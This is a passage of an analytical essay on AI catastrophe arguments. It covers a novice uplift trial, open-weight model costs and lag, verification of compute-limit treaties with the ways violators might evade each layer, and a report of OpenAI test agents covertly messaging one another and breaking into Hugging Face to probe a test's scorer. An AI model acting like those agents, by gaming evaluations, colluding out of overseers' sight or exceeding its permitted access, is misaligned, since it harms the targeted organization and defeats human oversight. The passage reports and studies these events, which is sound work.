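### What a null result with older models shows

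The result is good evidence against large effects from the models of 2025. Before the trial, specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27 per cent of participants with AI would complete the core tasks, and 12 per cent of those without. The true rate with AI was clearly much lower than 27 per cent. But so few people in either group succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it.

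A null result also does not explain why AI failed to help. Better models might change little if the obstacle was manual skill, but they could change a lot if the problem was bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chat transcripts and notebooks, focusing on one task that began with choosing materials and a method, which people can do on a computer. Of the 77 people in the AI group, the original analysis had counted 56 as requesting the right materials, and 12 completed the task. But only 29 of the 56 had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. So about 60 per cent of the apparent failures at the laboratory bench (27 of 44) had begun with a wrong choice at the computer. Joe Torres, one of the researchers who ran the trial, told the Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers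 that looked plausible but were wrong".

Among the 29 who chose correctly, 41 per cent succeeded. That may overstate how well the others would have done with good advice, since people who spotted the right choice may have been more careful. Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. This is a good reason to expect newer models to help more, but the finding comes from testing the advice, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models.

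Newer models still have weaknesses in laboratory work. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026), in *LabBench*, gave five of them records from 20 real projects and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41 per cent of the criteria. The models often had the necessary knowledge and used it when given a one-sentence hint. The sample is small, and Reilly and colleagues work for the start-up that made the test. Still, the pattern resembles the virology exam, where novices using the models did much worse than the models alone. A user who knows which hint to give should get more out of the models.

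The trial tested novices, which seriously limits what it can show about groups like Aum. Endo and his colleagues were not novices, and people with some scientific training are better able to recognize a wrong answer and ask again. Aum also had years, while the trial lasted eight weeks. In other ways the trial was easier than a real project, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as an estimate of the worst case.

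The trial also could not measure how many people would try in the first place, because it paid all participants by the hour, whether or not they had AI. Participants with AI started more of the tasks and got further through them, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Outside a trial, help with getting started might matter more than a slightly better success rate. When each person's chance of success is small, multiplying that chance by 1.4 multiplies the overall risk by about 1.4, but if ten times as many people try, the risk rises about tenfold.

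## Openly released AI models and how cheap dangerous AI could become

Aum Shinrikyo wanted a nuclear bomb as well as microbes and sarin. In 1993 it bought a sheep station in Western Australia, where members looked for uranium without success. Even a rich find would not have helped them much, because less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is the kind a bomb needs, and separating it takes an industrial plant.

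Nuclear weapons are scarce mainly because fissile material is hard to get. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. By the end of 1945 the United States had spent about $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, with more than 80 per cent going to Oak Ridge and Hanford, which made the material, and about 4 per cent to Los Alamos, which designed the bombs. A country that got the design for free would still have had to pay for nearly everything else, and would have needed several more kilograms of material for each extra bomb.

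An AI model has no such ingredient. It is a file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Finding the right numbers, a process called training, is the expensive part, and anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing. So the claim that dangerous AI could become cheap may refer to the cost of training a frontier model, of matching an old frontier model some years later, or of running and altering a model that someone else has published. These costs are moving in different directions.

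### Training at the frontier

The compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year, according to the research institute Epoch AI (2026). The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations, roughly 24 times as many as GPT-4, though this is a speculative estimate.

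Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses the same institute's data and finds that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023, or only about a doubling each year. Companies now disclose less, so outsiders may be missing some of the most expensive runs. Total spending has grown faster. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that pays for serving customers and running experiments, but a new competitor would need to do both too.

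On this measure frontier AI already resembles fissile material. Only a few rich organizations can afford it, and the price is rising.

### Matching an old frontier model

Once somebody has developed an AI capability, researchers find ways to reproduce it with less compute. Published estimates of how much the required compute falls each year include factors of about 3, about 6, and 16 to 60. The table shows how many operations a capability that needs 5 × 10^26 today would need after three years at each rate. The last column assumes a chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about what Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip from 2022, achieves in practice.

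| Yearly efficiency gain | Share of the original compute after three years | Operations | Chips needed for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 5 × 10^26 | 145,000 |
| 3 times | 1/27 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 5,400 |
| 6 times | 1/216 | 2.3 × 10^24 | 670 |
| 16 times | 1/4,096 | 1.2 × 10^23 | 35 |
| 60 times | 1/216,000 | 2.3 × 10^21 | fewer than one |

If the original run cost $500 million, the same capability would cost about $19 million after three years at a gain of 3 times a year, $2.3 million at 6 times and $120,000 at 16 times. If compute has grown fivefold a year while costs grew 3.5-fold, compute also gets about 30 per cent cheaper each year, which would cut each figure by roughly another two-thirds. Aum could have paid even the $19 million, so the faster rates matter more for people without that kind of funding. The gain of 60 times a year in the last row probably cannot continue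 for three years.

The estimates vary so much partly because they compare different models. Epoch AI publishes a table of models with their estimated training compute and their scores on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale.

| Model | Release | Training compute (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | 4.3 × 10^23 | 120 |
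| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 147 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

DeepSeek-V3 beat GPT-4 after 21 months with about a sixth of the compute, which implies that compute efficiency improved at least 2.8-fold a year. Gemma 2 9B came within a few points of GPT-4 after 15 months with about a fiftieth of the compute, which implies an improvement of about 21-fold a year. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4 in less than seven months with 1/86 of the compute, which is faster than any published rate. That result probably reflects xAI's wasteful use of compute, or outsiders' poor estimates of it, more than progress in general.

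Low figures for training compute can also mislead. Google trained Gemma 2 9B partly on the outputs of a larger model, and the table's compute figure leaves out the larger model's training. Someone starting from nothing could not get the same result with only the compute listed, though few people have to start from nothing.

### How far published models lag behind

Open-weight models let people skip training, so the lag that matters is the time a frontier capability takes to appear in a model that anyone can download. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that this lag had averaged four months since January. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag was six months on a stricter measure, which requires the open model to score higher than the closed one.

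The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking ability of AI models in July 2026. Its report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, in which a model must work its way through a whole network, GLM-5.2 matched a closed model almost seven months older. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

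More recent figures are similar. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind on hacking. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched a general score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

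The real gap may be wider than four months. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers aim more directly at the public ones. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it seven or eight months. Closed developers also keep some of their best models private. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that the gap could grow to nine months, because the United States is restricting Chinese companies' access to rented chips and American developers are making it harder for rivals to train on their models' outputs.

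Even nine months is short compared with how long nuclear weapons took to spread. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after the United States did, and North Korea, the most recent nuclear state, tested its first after 61 years. Governments therefore had time to negotiate treaties, set up inspections and learn how to guard warheads.

The lag exists because some developers choose to publish their models. Restraint here is a weakest-link good of the kind Hirshleifer described, because the protection it gives depends on the least restrained developer. More than a dozen organizations have released open-weight models. If 12 could each build a model with some dangerous ability, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one did would be about 72 per cent. As with the unilateralist's curse, one well-meaning misjudgement would be enough.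 Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in 2026 and decided against it. A ban there would not have bound the Chinese companies that publish the strongest open models.

### Running and altering a published model

Once a model is public, using it costs very little compared with training it. AISI calculated the price of one long simulated attack, in which a model processes 100 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write). The attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro was much weaker on these attacks. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of about $1,000 per browser version.

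The price of a given level of AI performance is also falling fast. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that it has dropped by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Yeniçağ's article on the same research, *Yapay zekada benzeri görülmemiş ucuzlama rallisi*, reports that scoring 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science questions cost about $0.30 a question in January 2025 and $0.0004 about a year and a half later. It also reports that the decline slowed over two years from 66 per cent a quarter to 32 per cent. But 32 per cent a quarter is still nearly a fivefold fall each year.

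Hardware still limits what people can do at home. The strongest open-weight models need a server with several specialized chips, which a user can rent. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card reach a given level of frontier performance within a year. The gap at any one time is still large. On the index that Tom's Hardware cites, the leading closed model scores 65 and the leading open one 47, while a model that people can often run on their own machines scores 20.

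Altering a published model is also cheap. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily, and the developer can no longer ban them. In tests by Britain's AISI, the open-weight models' safeguards made almost no difference. When AISI and its American counterpart later jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model helped with attacks without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

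### Whether the dangerous abilities become cheap as well

All of these prices are for abilities that models already have. Nobody has shown that any existing model, open or closed, could end civilization, and falling prices do not make the argument's first premise more likely to be true. Whether an unproven premise can still justify action is a separate question. The trial with novices also found that 2025 models gave them little measurable help, and novices are the people for whom cheap AI would matter most.

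The most dangerous abilities might also appear only in the newest and largest systems, where costs are rising. There is some evidence for this in hacking. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen, and its July results cannot show whether open models will make similar jumps. The open model GLM-5.2 stalled at about step 11 of a 32-step simulated attack on a network with no active defenders. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed models.

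This argument is good about timing but weaker about the long run. If an ability appears in a closed model at some level of general capability, the trends above suggest that an open model will reach that level within about a year. The ability might still depend on scale in a way that better methods cannot replace, for example because an attack needs millions of copies running at once. In that case, limited access to chips would restrict the ability much as limited access to plutonium restricts nuclear weapons.

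About 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the chip supply chain as narrow enough to monitor. But chips are easier to smuggle than reactors. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of them to China through Malaysia. Efficiency gains also affect any plan to monitor training. The oversight that Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* covers the use of thousands of chips for several months. In the efficiency table, matching Grok 4 after three years would still take about that many chips if efficiency tripled each year, but fewer if it rose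 sixfold each year.

Defenders will normally have stronger models than attackers, because the best closed models are ahead of open ones. AISI describes this lag as a window to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards. Open models also help defenders. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff used the open model GLM-5.2 in their defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. In the same article, a critic, Papadatos, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

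The Firefox result supports him. The defenders had already found and fixed the flaws, so a better model would not have helped them. But an attacker with an older, cheaper model could exploit the delay before the fix reached users.

How much a stronger model helps defenders depends on the kind of harm. A hacking attack works against a particular piece of software, and last year's attack may fail against this year's version. Human immune systems are not updated this way, so if a model could ever help a small group make a pandemic microbe, the same help would be about as dangerous a few years later, unless vaccines, air filtering or screening of DNA orders had improved. A six-month lead is useful for patching software but much too short to stockpile vaccines for several billion people.

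### Recalling a published model

Governments can take fissile material back. South Africa dismantled its six nuclear bombs around 1990, and international inspectors could then check its stocks of uranium. Between 1993 and 2013, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of bomb-grade uranium, enough for about 20,000 warheads, into fuel for American power stations. Governments cannot take back a published AI model, because people can copy it and run it on private, unmonitored machines. AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

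Testing a model before publication has limited value because the same weights can become more capable later. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes tests in which the company Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as many tokens. The length of hacking task the model could handle, measured by the time a human expert would need, rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. GPT-5.3 Codex is a closed model, so OpenAI could withdraw it. With an open model, anyone could wait for prices to fall and then run it with more tokens than any tester had tried. A developer might publish a model in good faith after careful tests and learn two years later that it could do more than the tests showed.

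Publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, but the danger does not necessarily grow. Newer models surpass the old one, and the software it could attack may become more secure. People still have copies of weights published in 2023, but these are now hardly worth an attacker's time. The worry is an ability that would still be dangerous after everyone had years to prepare. Once a model with that ability was published, the ability would remain available to attackers.

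## Proposed limits on AI training and whether violations could be detected

Nobody can recall a published model, so some people want governments to agree on limits that apply before a dangerous model exists. Such an agreement needs verification, because a government that holds back will want to know that its rivals are doing the same. The argument's fourth premise is that nobody could detect a defection and stop it in time. Training a frontier model takes a great many chips, which inspectors can count, but people often take the premise for granted with AI because software is easy to hide.

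### How small a training run the limits would cover

Most proposals limit the compute used in a training run. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would let governments stop any run above an agreed size. They prefer a limit on compute to one based on tests of a model's abilities, because tests can miss dangers nobody thought of and a compute limit applies before the model exists. They mention 10^25 operations as a possible first ceiling.

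The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organization that expects superintelligent AI to be catastrophic, published a stricter draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips and keep it at a monitored site. The treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training, because such research would allow developers to train more capable models within the same limit.

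The table uses the same chip speed as before and assumes that each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Size of run (operations) | Where the figure comes from | Chips for a 100-day run | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Monitoring begins in the draft treaty | 3 | 4 kW |
| 10^24 | Ban in the draft treaty | 290 | 0.4 MW |
| 10^25 | Ceiling in other proposals | 2,900 | 4 MW |
| 5 × 10^26 | Grok 4 | 145,000 | 200 MW |

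A site that trains a model like Grok 4 in 100 days uses as much electricity as about 170,000 American homes and would be very hard to hide. A site could break the draft treaty's ban while using only about as much as a large supermarket. So whether AI restraint can be verified depends a lot on where the limit is set. The draft treaty's limit would have ruled out GPT-4 and most of the open-weight models that have since matched it. It would therefore give more protection than a limit at today's frontier, but would be much harder to police.

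Registration is meant to close this gap. A cluster of 16 chips would need about five years to reach 10^24 operations, but 18 such clusters linked over the internet could do it in about 100 days. Scher and Thiergart, two researchers at the institute, regard such distributed training as one of the main difficulties, which is partly why they would track chips instead of looking for secret data centres.

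### Six ways to check

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four checks. Inspectors would confirm that companies and governments had accurately declared their training and deployment, and that the declared models met the agreed rules. They would also look for undeclared work in known data centres, and for hidden data centres or scattered collections of chips. The weakest-link rule applies here too. If three checks each caught 99 per cent of violations and the fourth caught 40 per cent, the whole system would catch about 40 per cent.

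Testing the products companies sell would not be enough. A developer could use a model privately, for example to speed up its own research, and tests of a public model reveal little about how the developer trained it.

The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

| Layer | What exists | What needs development | How a violator might evade it |
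|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Versions from several chip makers | Designs that a hostile government cannot break | Tamper with the chip or hide a flaw in its design |
| Taps on the traffic between chips | Mostly designs and early research | The devices, and software to compare traffic with the declared work | Encrypt or disguise the traffic |
| Sensors for power, heat and similar signals | Ordinary meters, and methods for rerunning parts of a training run | Reliable estimates of the power a given job should use | Hide a run within the margin of error |
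| Whistleblower programmes | Precedents in other fields | Protection for staff and regular contact with inspectors | Use a few carefully chosen people |
| Interviews with staff | Long use in arms control | Agreed limits on the questions | Coach people to lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies that already do this | Ways for smaller states to rely on the findings | Ordinary counter-intelligence |

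The first layer, security features built into the chips, would reveal the most. Secure boot makes a chip run only approved system software, which could then sign a record of the code and data used to make each model. The UK's AI Security Institute has already used related features in a trial of confidential safety tests with Anthropic. But Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024, and engineers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million insecure chips, roughly the number Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost about $120 billion.

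Taps and sensors avoid some of this because inspectors can add them to existing chips. Both sides would vet the devices to make sure they could not steal the models. Inspectors would use the sensors to work out how much computing a data centre did, then ask the operator to account for all of it. But if they could account for only 95 per cent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the remaining work, equivalent to that of 5,000 chips, could include a training run of 10^25 operations completed in about two months.

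The last three layers depend on people, so governments could start using them soon. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4. If each had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be 94 per cent. The same arithmetic that made large numbers of actors so dangerous earlier makes violations by large teams harder to hide. With 20 people the chance falls to 18 per cent, and small teams will become easier to run as AI does more of the engineering. One per cent may also be far too high in a state that punishes informers. The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in a secret biological weapons programme after signing the 1972 treaty that banned such weapons, and the first senior scientist to reveal it defected only in 1989.

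Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every method of evasion they identified for the six layers, but many of these answers are still only proposals. They expect violators could get around the chip, tap and sensor layers until researchers make substantial progress. Funding has been small for the size of the task. They count $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for one leading approach, and another $2 million to $10 million announced in 2025 for a wider group of chip-based methods.

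### What nuclear inspectors can and cannot detect

Nuclear safeguards are the obvious comparison, because inspectors have been refining them for more than half a century. A country first declares its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and inspectors compare its records with what they can count, weigh and sample. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved material between visits.

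Nuclear material accounting works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, and less well for liquids and powders. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho has a planned output of about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 per cent error would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the International Atomic Energy Agency's measure of 8 kg each. Using power meters to account for AI training has the same problem, because a small percentage error in a large total could hide a violation.

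Inspectors also use environmental sampling, in which they wipe surfaces with cloths and laboratories analyse particles too small to see. The mix of isotopes in a particle can show whether someone enriched uranium or separated plutonium at the site, and roughly when. In 1992 North Korea claimed to have separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but samples pointed to several occasions over several years.

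The inspectors had caught a false declaration, but this did not stop North Korea from building a bomb. It refused to let them visit two suspected waste sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal froze its plutonium production but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first weapon in 2006. In the 14 years between the warning and the test, governments could not agree on a response that worked. In 2010 North Korea surprised visiting American scientists by showing them a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges at a site where inspectors had worked until the previous year.

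In 2002, an Iranian exile group drew attention to a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. The next year, Iran renovated rooms at a Tehran workshop before letting International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors take samples there, but the samples still contained enriched uranium. The agency concluded that Iran had hidden its enrichment work for 18 years. In 2009, American, British and French leaders revealed another plant, at Fordow, before it had begun to operate. Environmental sampling confirmed a good deal, but inspectors often needed outsiders to tell them where to look. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. Inspectors can also lose access suddenly. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, they lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

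A training run leaves no physical residue, so if the operators delete their records, the chips look much as they did before. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that any trained expert can check. One treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. There is no measurement of whether an AI model is dangerous that experts on both sides would accept. Inspectors can therefore, in principle, enforce a limit on compute, but they can't tell whether it is set at the right level.

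### When adequate verification is not enough

Paul Nitze, an American arms negotiator, told the Senate in 1988 that verification was good enough if the United States could detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. This arms control standard, often called adequate or effective verification, allows small violations and some delay in detection.

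Both allowances made sense for nuclear weapons. New START, the treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each until it expired in February 2026, could tolerate some cheating because 50 hidden warheads would not have let either side escape retaliation. The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long it would take to make a bomb. It aims to detect the loss of separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within a month, and of low-enriched uranium within a year.

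If one training run could cause an unrecoverable failure, a single forbidden run is a significant violation, and a response after it ends may come too late. Suppose somebody attempts a forbidden run once every ten years and any completed run is fatal. For civilization to have a 90 per cent chance of surviving a century, inspectors would need to stop each attempt with a probability of about 99 per cent. For a 99 per cent chance, they would need about 99.9 per cent. No inspectorate's record comes close to showing that it can perform this well.

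The demand for near perfection comes almost entirely from the premise that any completed run is fatal. If each completed run had a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster, inspectors who stopped only half of the attempted runs would leave a 95 per cent chance of getting through the same century without a disaster. The risk of getting caught also deters violations. A government might not attempt a run if it had an even chance of being caught and facing sanctions or sabotage, and the actors able to run thousands of chips for months are mostly governments and companies with plenty to lose.

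Very sensitive monitoring also produces false alarms. If inspectors checked 1,000 data centres a month and wrongly suspected 1 per cent, they would raise ten false alarms each month. Baker and colleagues suggest a ladder of responses to ambiguous signs, from a request for an explanation to a temporary halt at the site. Each step takes time, but acting at once on any suspicion could start the conflict the agreement was meant to prevent.

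### Speed and detection

Suppose that inspectors have a fixed chance *d* of detecting a violation in each month that it continues. If the months are independent, the chance of detecting a violation that lasts *T* months is

1 − (1 − *d*)^*T*

| Monthly chance of detection | Violation lasts one week | One month | Three months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 20% | 49% | 74% |
| 50% | 16% | 50% | 88% | 98% |
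| 90% | 44% | 90% | 99.9% | more than 99.9% |

If inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation each month, they catch 98 per cent of violations that last six months but only half of those that last one month. A system that worked well against a slow nuclear programme could therefore fail against a quick training run, even if the inspectors were just as skilled.

Detection also has to leave governments time to respond. If they need two months, they must detect a violation at least two months before it ends. With the same 50 per cent chance of detection each month, the chance of detecting a violation in time falls to 94 per cent if it lasts six months and 50 per cent if it lasts three, and a violation that lasts two months or less always succeeds.

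Assuming that the chance of detection is independent from month to month probably overstates how many violators inspectors would catch over time, because a hiding place that works in January will probably work in February. If inspectors found half the violators in the first month and could never find the rest, they would still have caught only 50 per cent after six months.

Finishing a training run faster takes more chips, and a larger cluster is easier to find. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 2,900 chips for 100 days or 41,000 for a week. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance per month of noticing each hidden group of 1,000 chips, they have an 88 per cent chance of detecting the run however fast the violator does it, because the product of chips and months stays the same. Better methods would help the violator by reducing the compute needed. A threefold reduction would lower the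 chance of detection to 51 per cent, and a ninefold reduction, which is about two years of progress at the slowest published rate, would lower it to 21 per cent.

A declared data centre could break the rules between inspections. A site with 145,000 chips, enough to train Grok 4 in 100 days, could finish a run of 10^25 operations in about two days. Its owner might follow the rules for years, then expel the inspectors and have a forbidden model two days later. Monthly inspections could not prevent that, so some proposals would build limits into the equipment. Scher and Thiergart favour connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow links out of it. Such a group could still run models that answer users' questions, but it could not easily join others to train a large model, and alone it would need about six years for 10^25 operations.

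Another proposal is a chip that stops working unless it regularly receives a new licence. This would also limit hidden clusters, but it depends on tamper-proofing that engineers have not achieved. Whoever issued the licences could also use them to shut down another country's AI industry, so Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

### Easier than sceptics think, or harder?

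Optimists' best argument that violations could be detected is that the supply of chips passes through a few companies. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and track it until it is destroyed, without searching the world for data centres. Hiding a site also creates new ways to get caught. A state that put one under water to avoid satellites might have to hire one of the few firms that know how to build underwater data centres, and the firm's engineers could reveal the project.

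Scher and Thiergart add that access can substitute for technology. Most of the verification devices are years away, but inspectors could visit data centres, count chips and install cameras now if governments let them in. They conclude that verification is probably feasible even if it is needed very soon, given strong political will. Sceptics would answer that this political will is missing, and that countries are likely to find it only after a serious scare. The Cuban missile crisis led rivals to cooperate, but another scare could do the same only if people survived it.

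Several difficulties would remain even with good will. Ordinary businesses use the same chips as weapons designers, whereas few civilian activities need highly enriched uranium. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, in an article cited by Fujimoto and Benz, point out that private companies lead AI development and that AI changes so quickly that the technology would have moved on before negotiators finished. The six layers would also mostly miss small training runs and stolen or published models adapted on a few machines. Baker and colleagues think verification could give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread. Because of these gaps, they do not claim it could hold back any particular ability for ever.

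This seems the most reasonable case for verification. If governments agree to inspections, it makes the fourth premise false for the largest training runs, at least for some years. The premise becomes more plausible as dangerous runs get smaller, and at 290 chips inspectors would probably depend mainly on chip records and informers.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

No government has accepted a limit on AI training that other governments could check. Companies voluntarily paused some of their training in 2026.

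After President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) announced that the two countries would hold regular discussions of AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said they would take place by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that before President Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing models, keeping humans in control and warning each other of serious incidents.

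An incident channel could be useful without any limit on training, but it would require several steps. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which ones to pass on. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. China is close enough to the US to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for either side to hold back.

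After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said both presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. An outside inspector would find it very hard to tell whether an officer had weighed a decision or merely approved a machine's advice. Trump has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

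The strictest existing limits on compute are American export controls, which one country imposes on another without an agreement. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened them to cover chips that Chinese organizations rent in data centres abroad. This may help American officials keep track of chips. But Bessent said that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy because it was building its own supply, which he thought was many years behind. A separate Chinese supply would weaken the optimists' argument, which relies on there being only a few chip makers, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well.

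The main step inside the United States is the voluntary accord that six technology companies signed with the White House in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that officials met the companies on 3 December to set dates. Each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December to monitor the safety of its models, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. Each also aims to have an independent committee of its board review whether it is keeping the accord by the January date. None of these steps limits how large a model a company may train, and they do not apply to anyone who has not signed, including companies in China.

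## The AI break-ins of 2026 and whether failures can be recovered from

Some companies paused AI training in 2026 because AI agents had broken into computer systems they were not supposed to access. An agent is an AI model that acts through software tools, for example by running commands on a computer. The break-ins test the common claims that an AI failure would happen too fast for people to stop and that people could not recover from the first one.

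The best-documented case is the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and in a longer technical report. Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and wrote a separate account, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

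### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In early July OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure their full abilities, it had left out some of the safeguards its products use. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. But some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI later found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93 per cent were among those 198.

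About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's count of about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July, or one every 22 seconds on average. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

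Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort security alerts, caught the intrusion, and the company cut off the attackers on 13 July. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) three days later, it still did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI did not know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

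OpenAI began investigating on 19 July, when an alert flagged odd activity in its own research systems, which the agents had gone on to attack. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this is how OpenAI learned it was the source. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

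| Interval | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, during training, to the start of the break-in at Hugging Face | 12 May to 11 July | 60 days |
| Alert after which OpenAI let the test continue, to the start of the break-in | 27 June to 11 July | 14 days |
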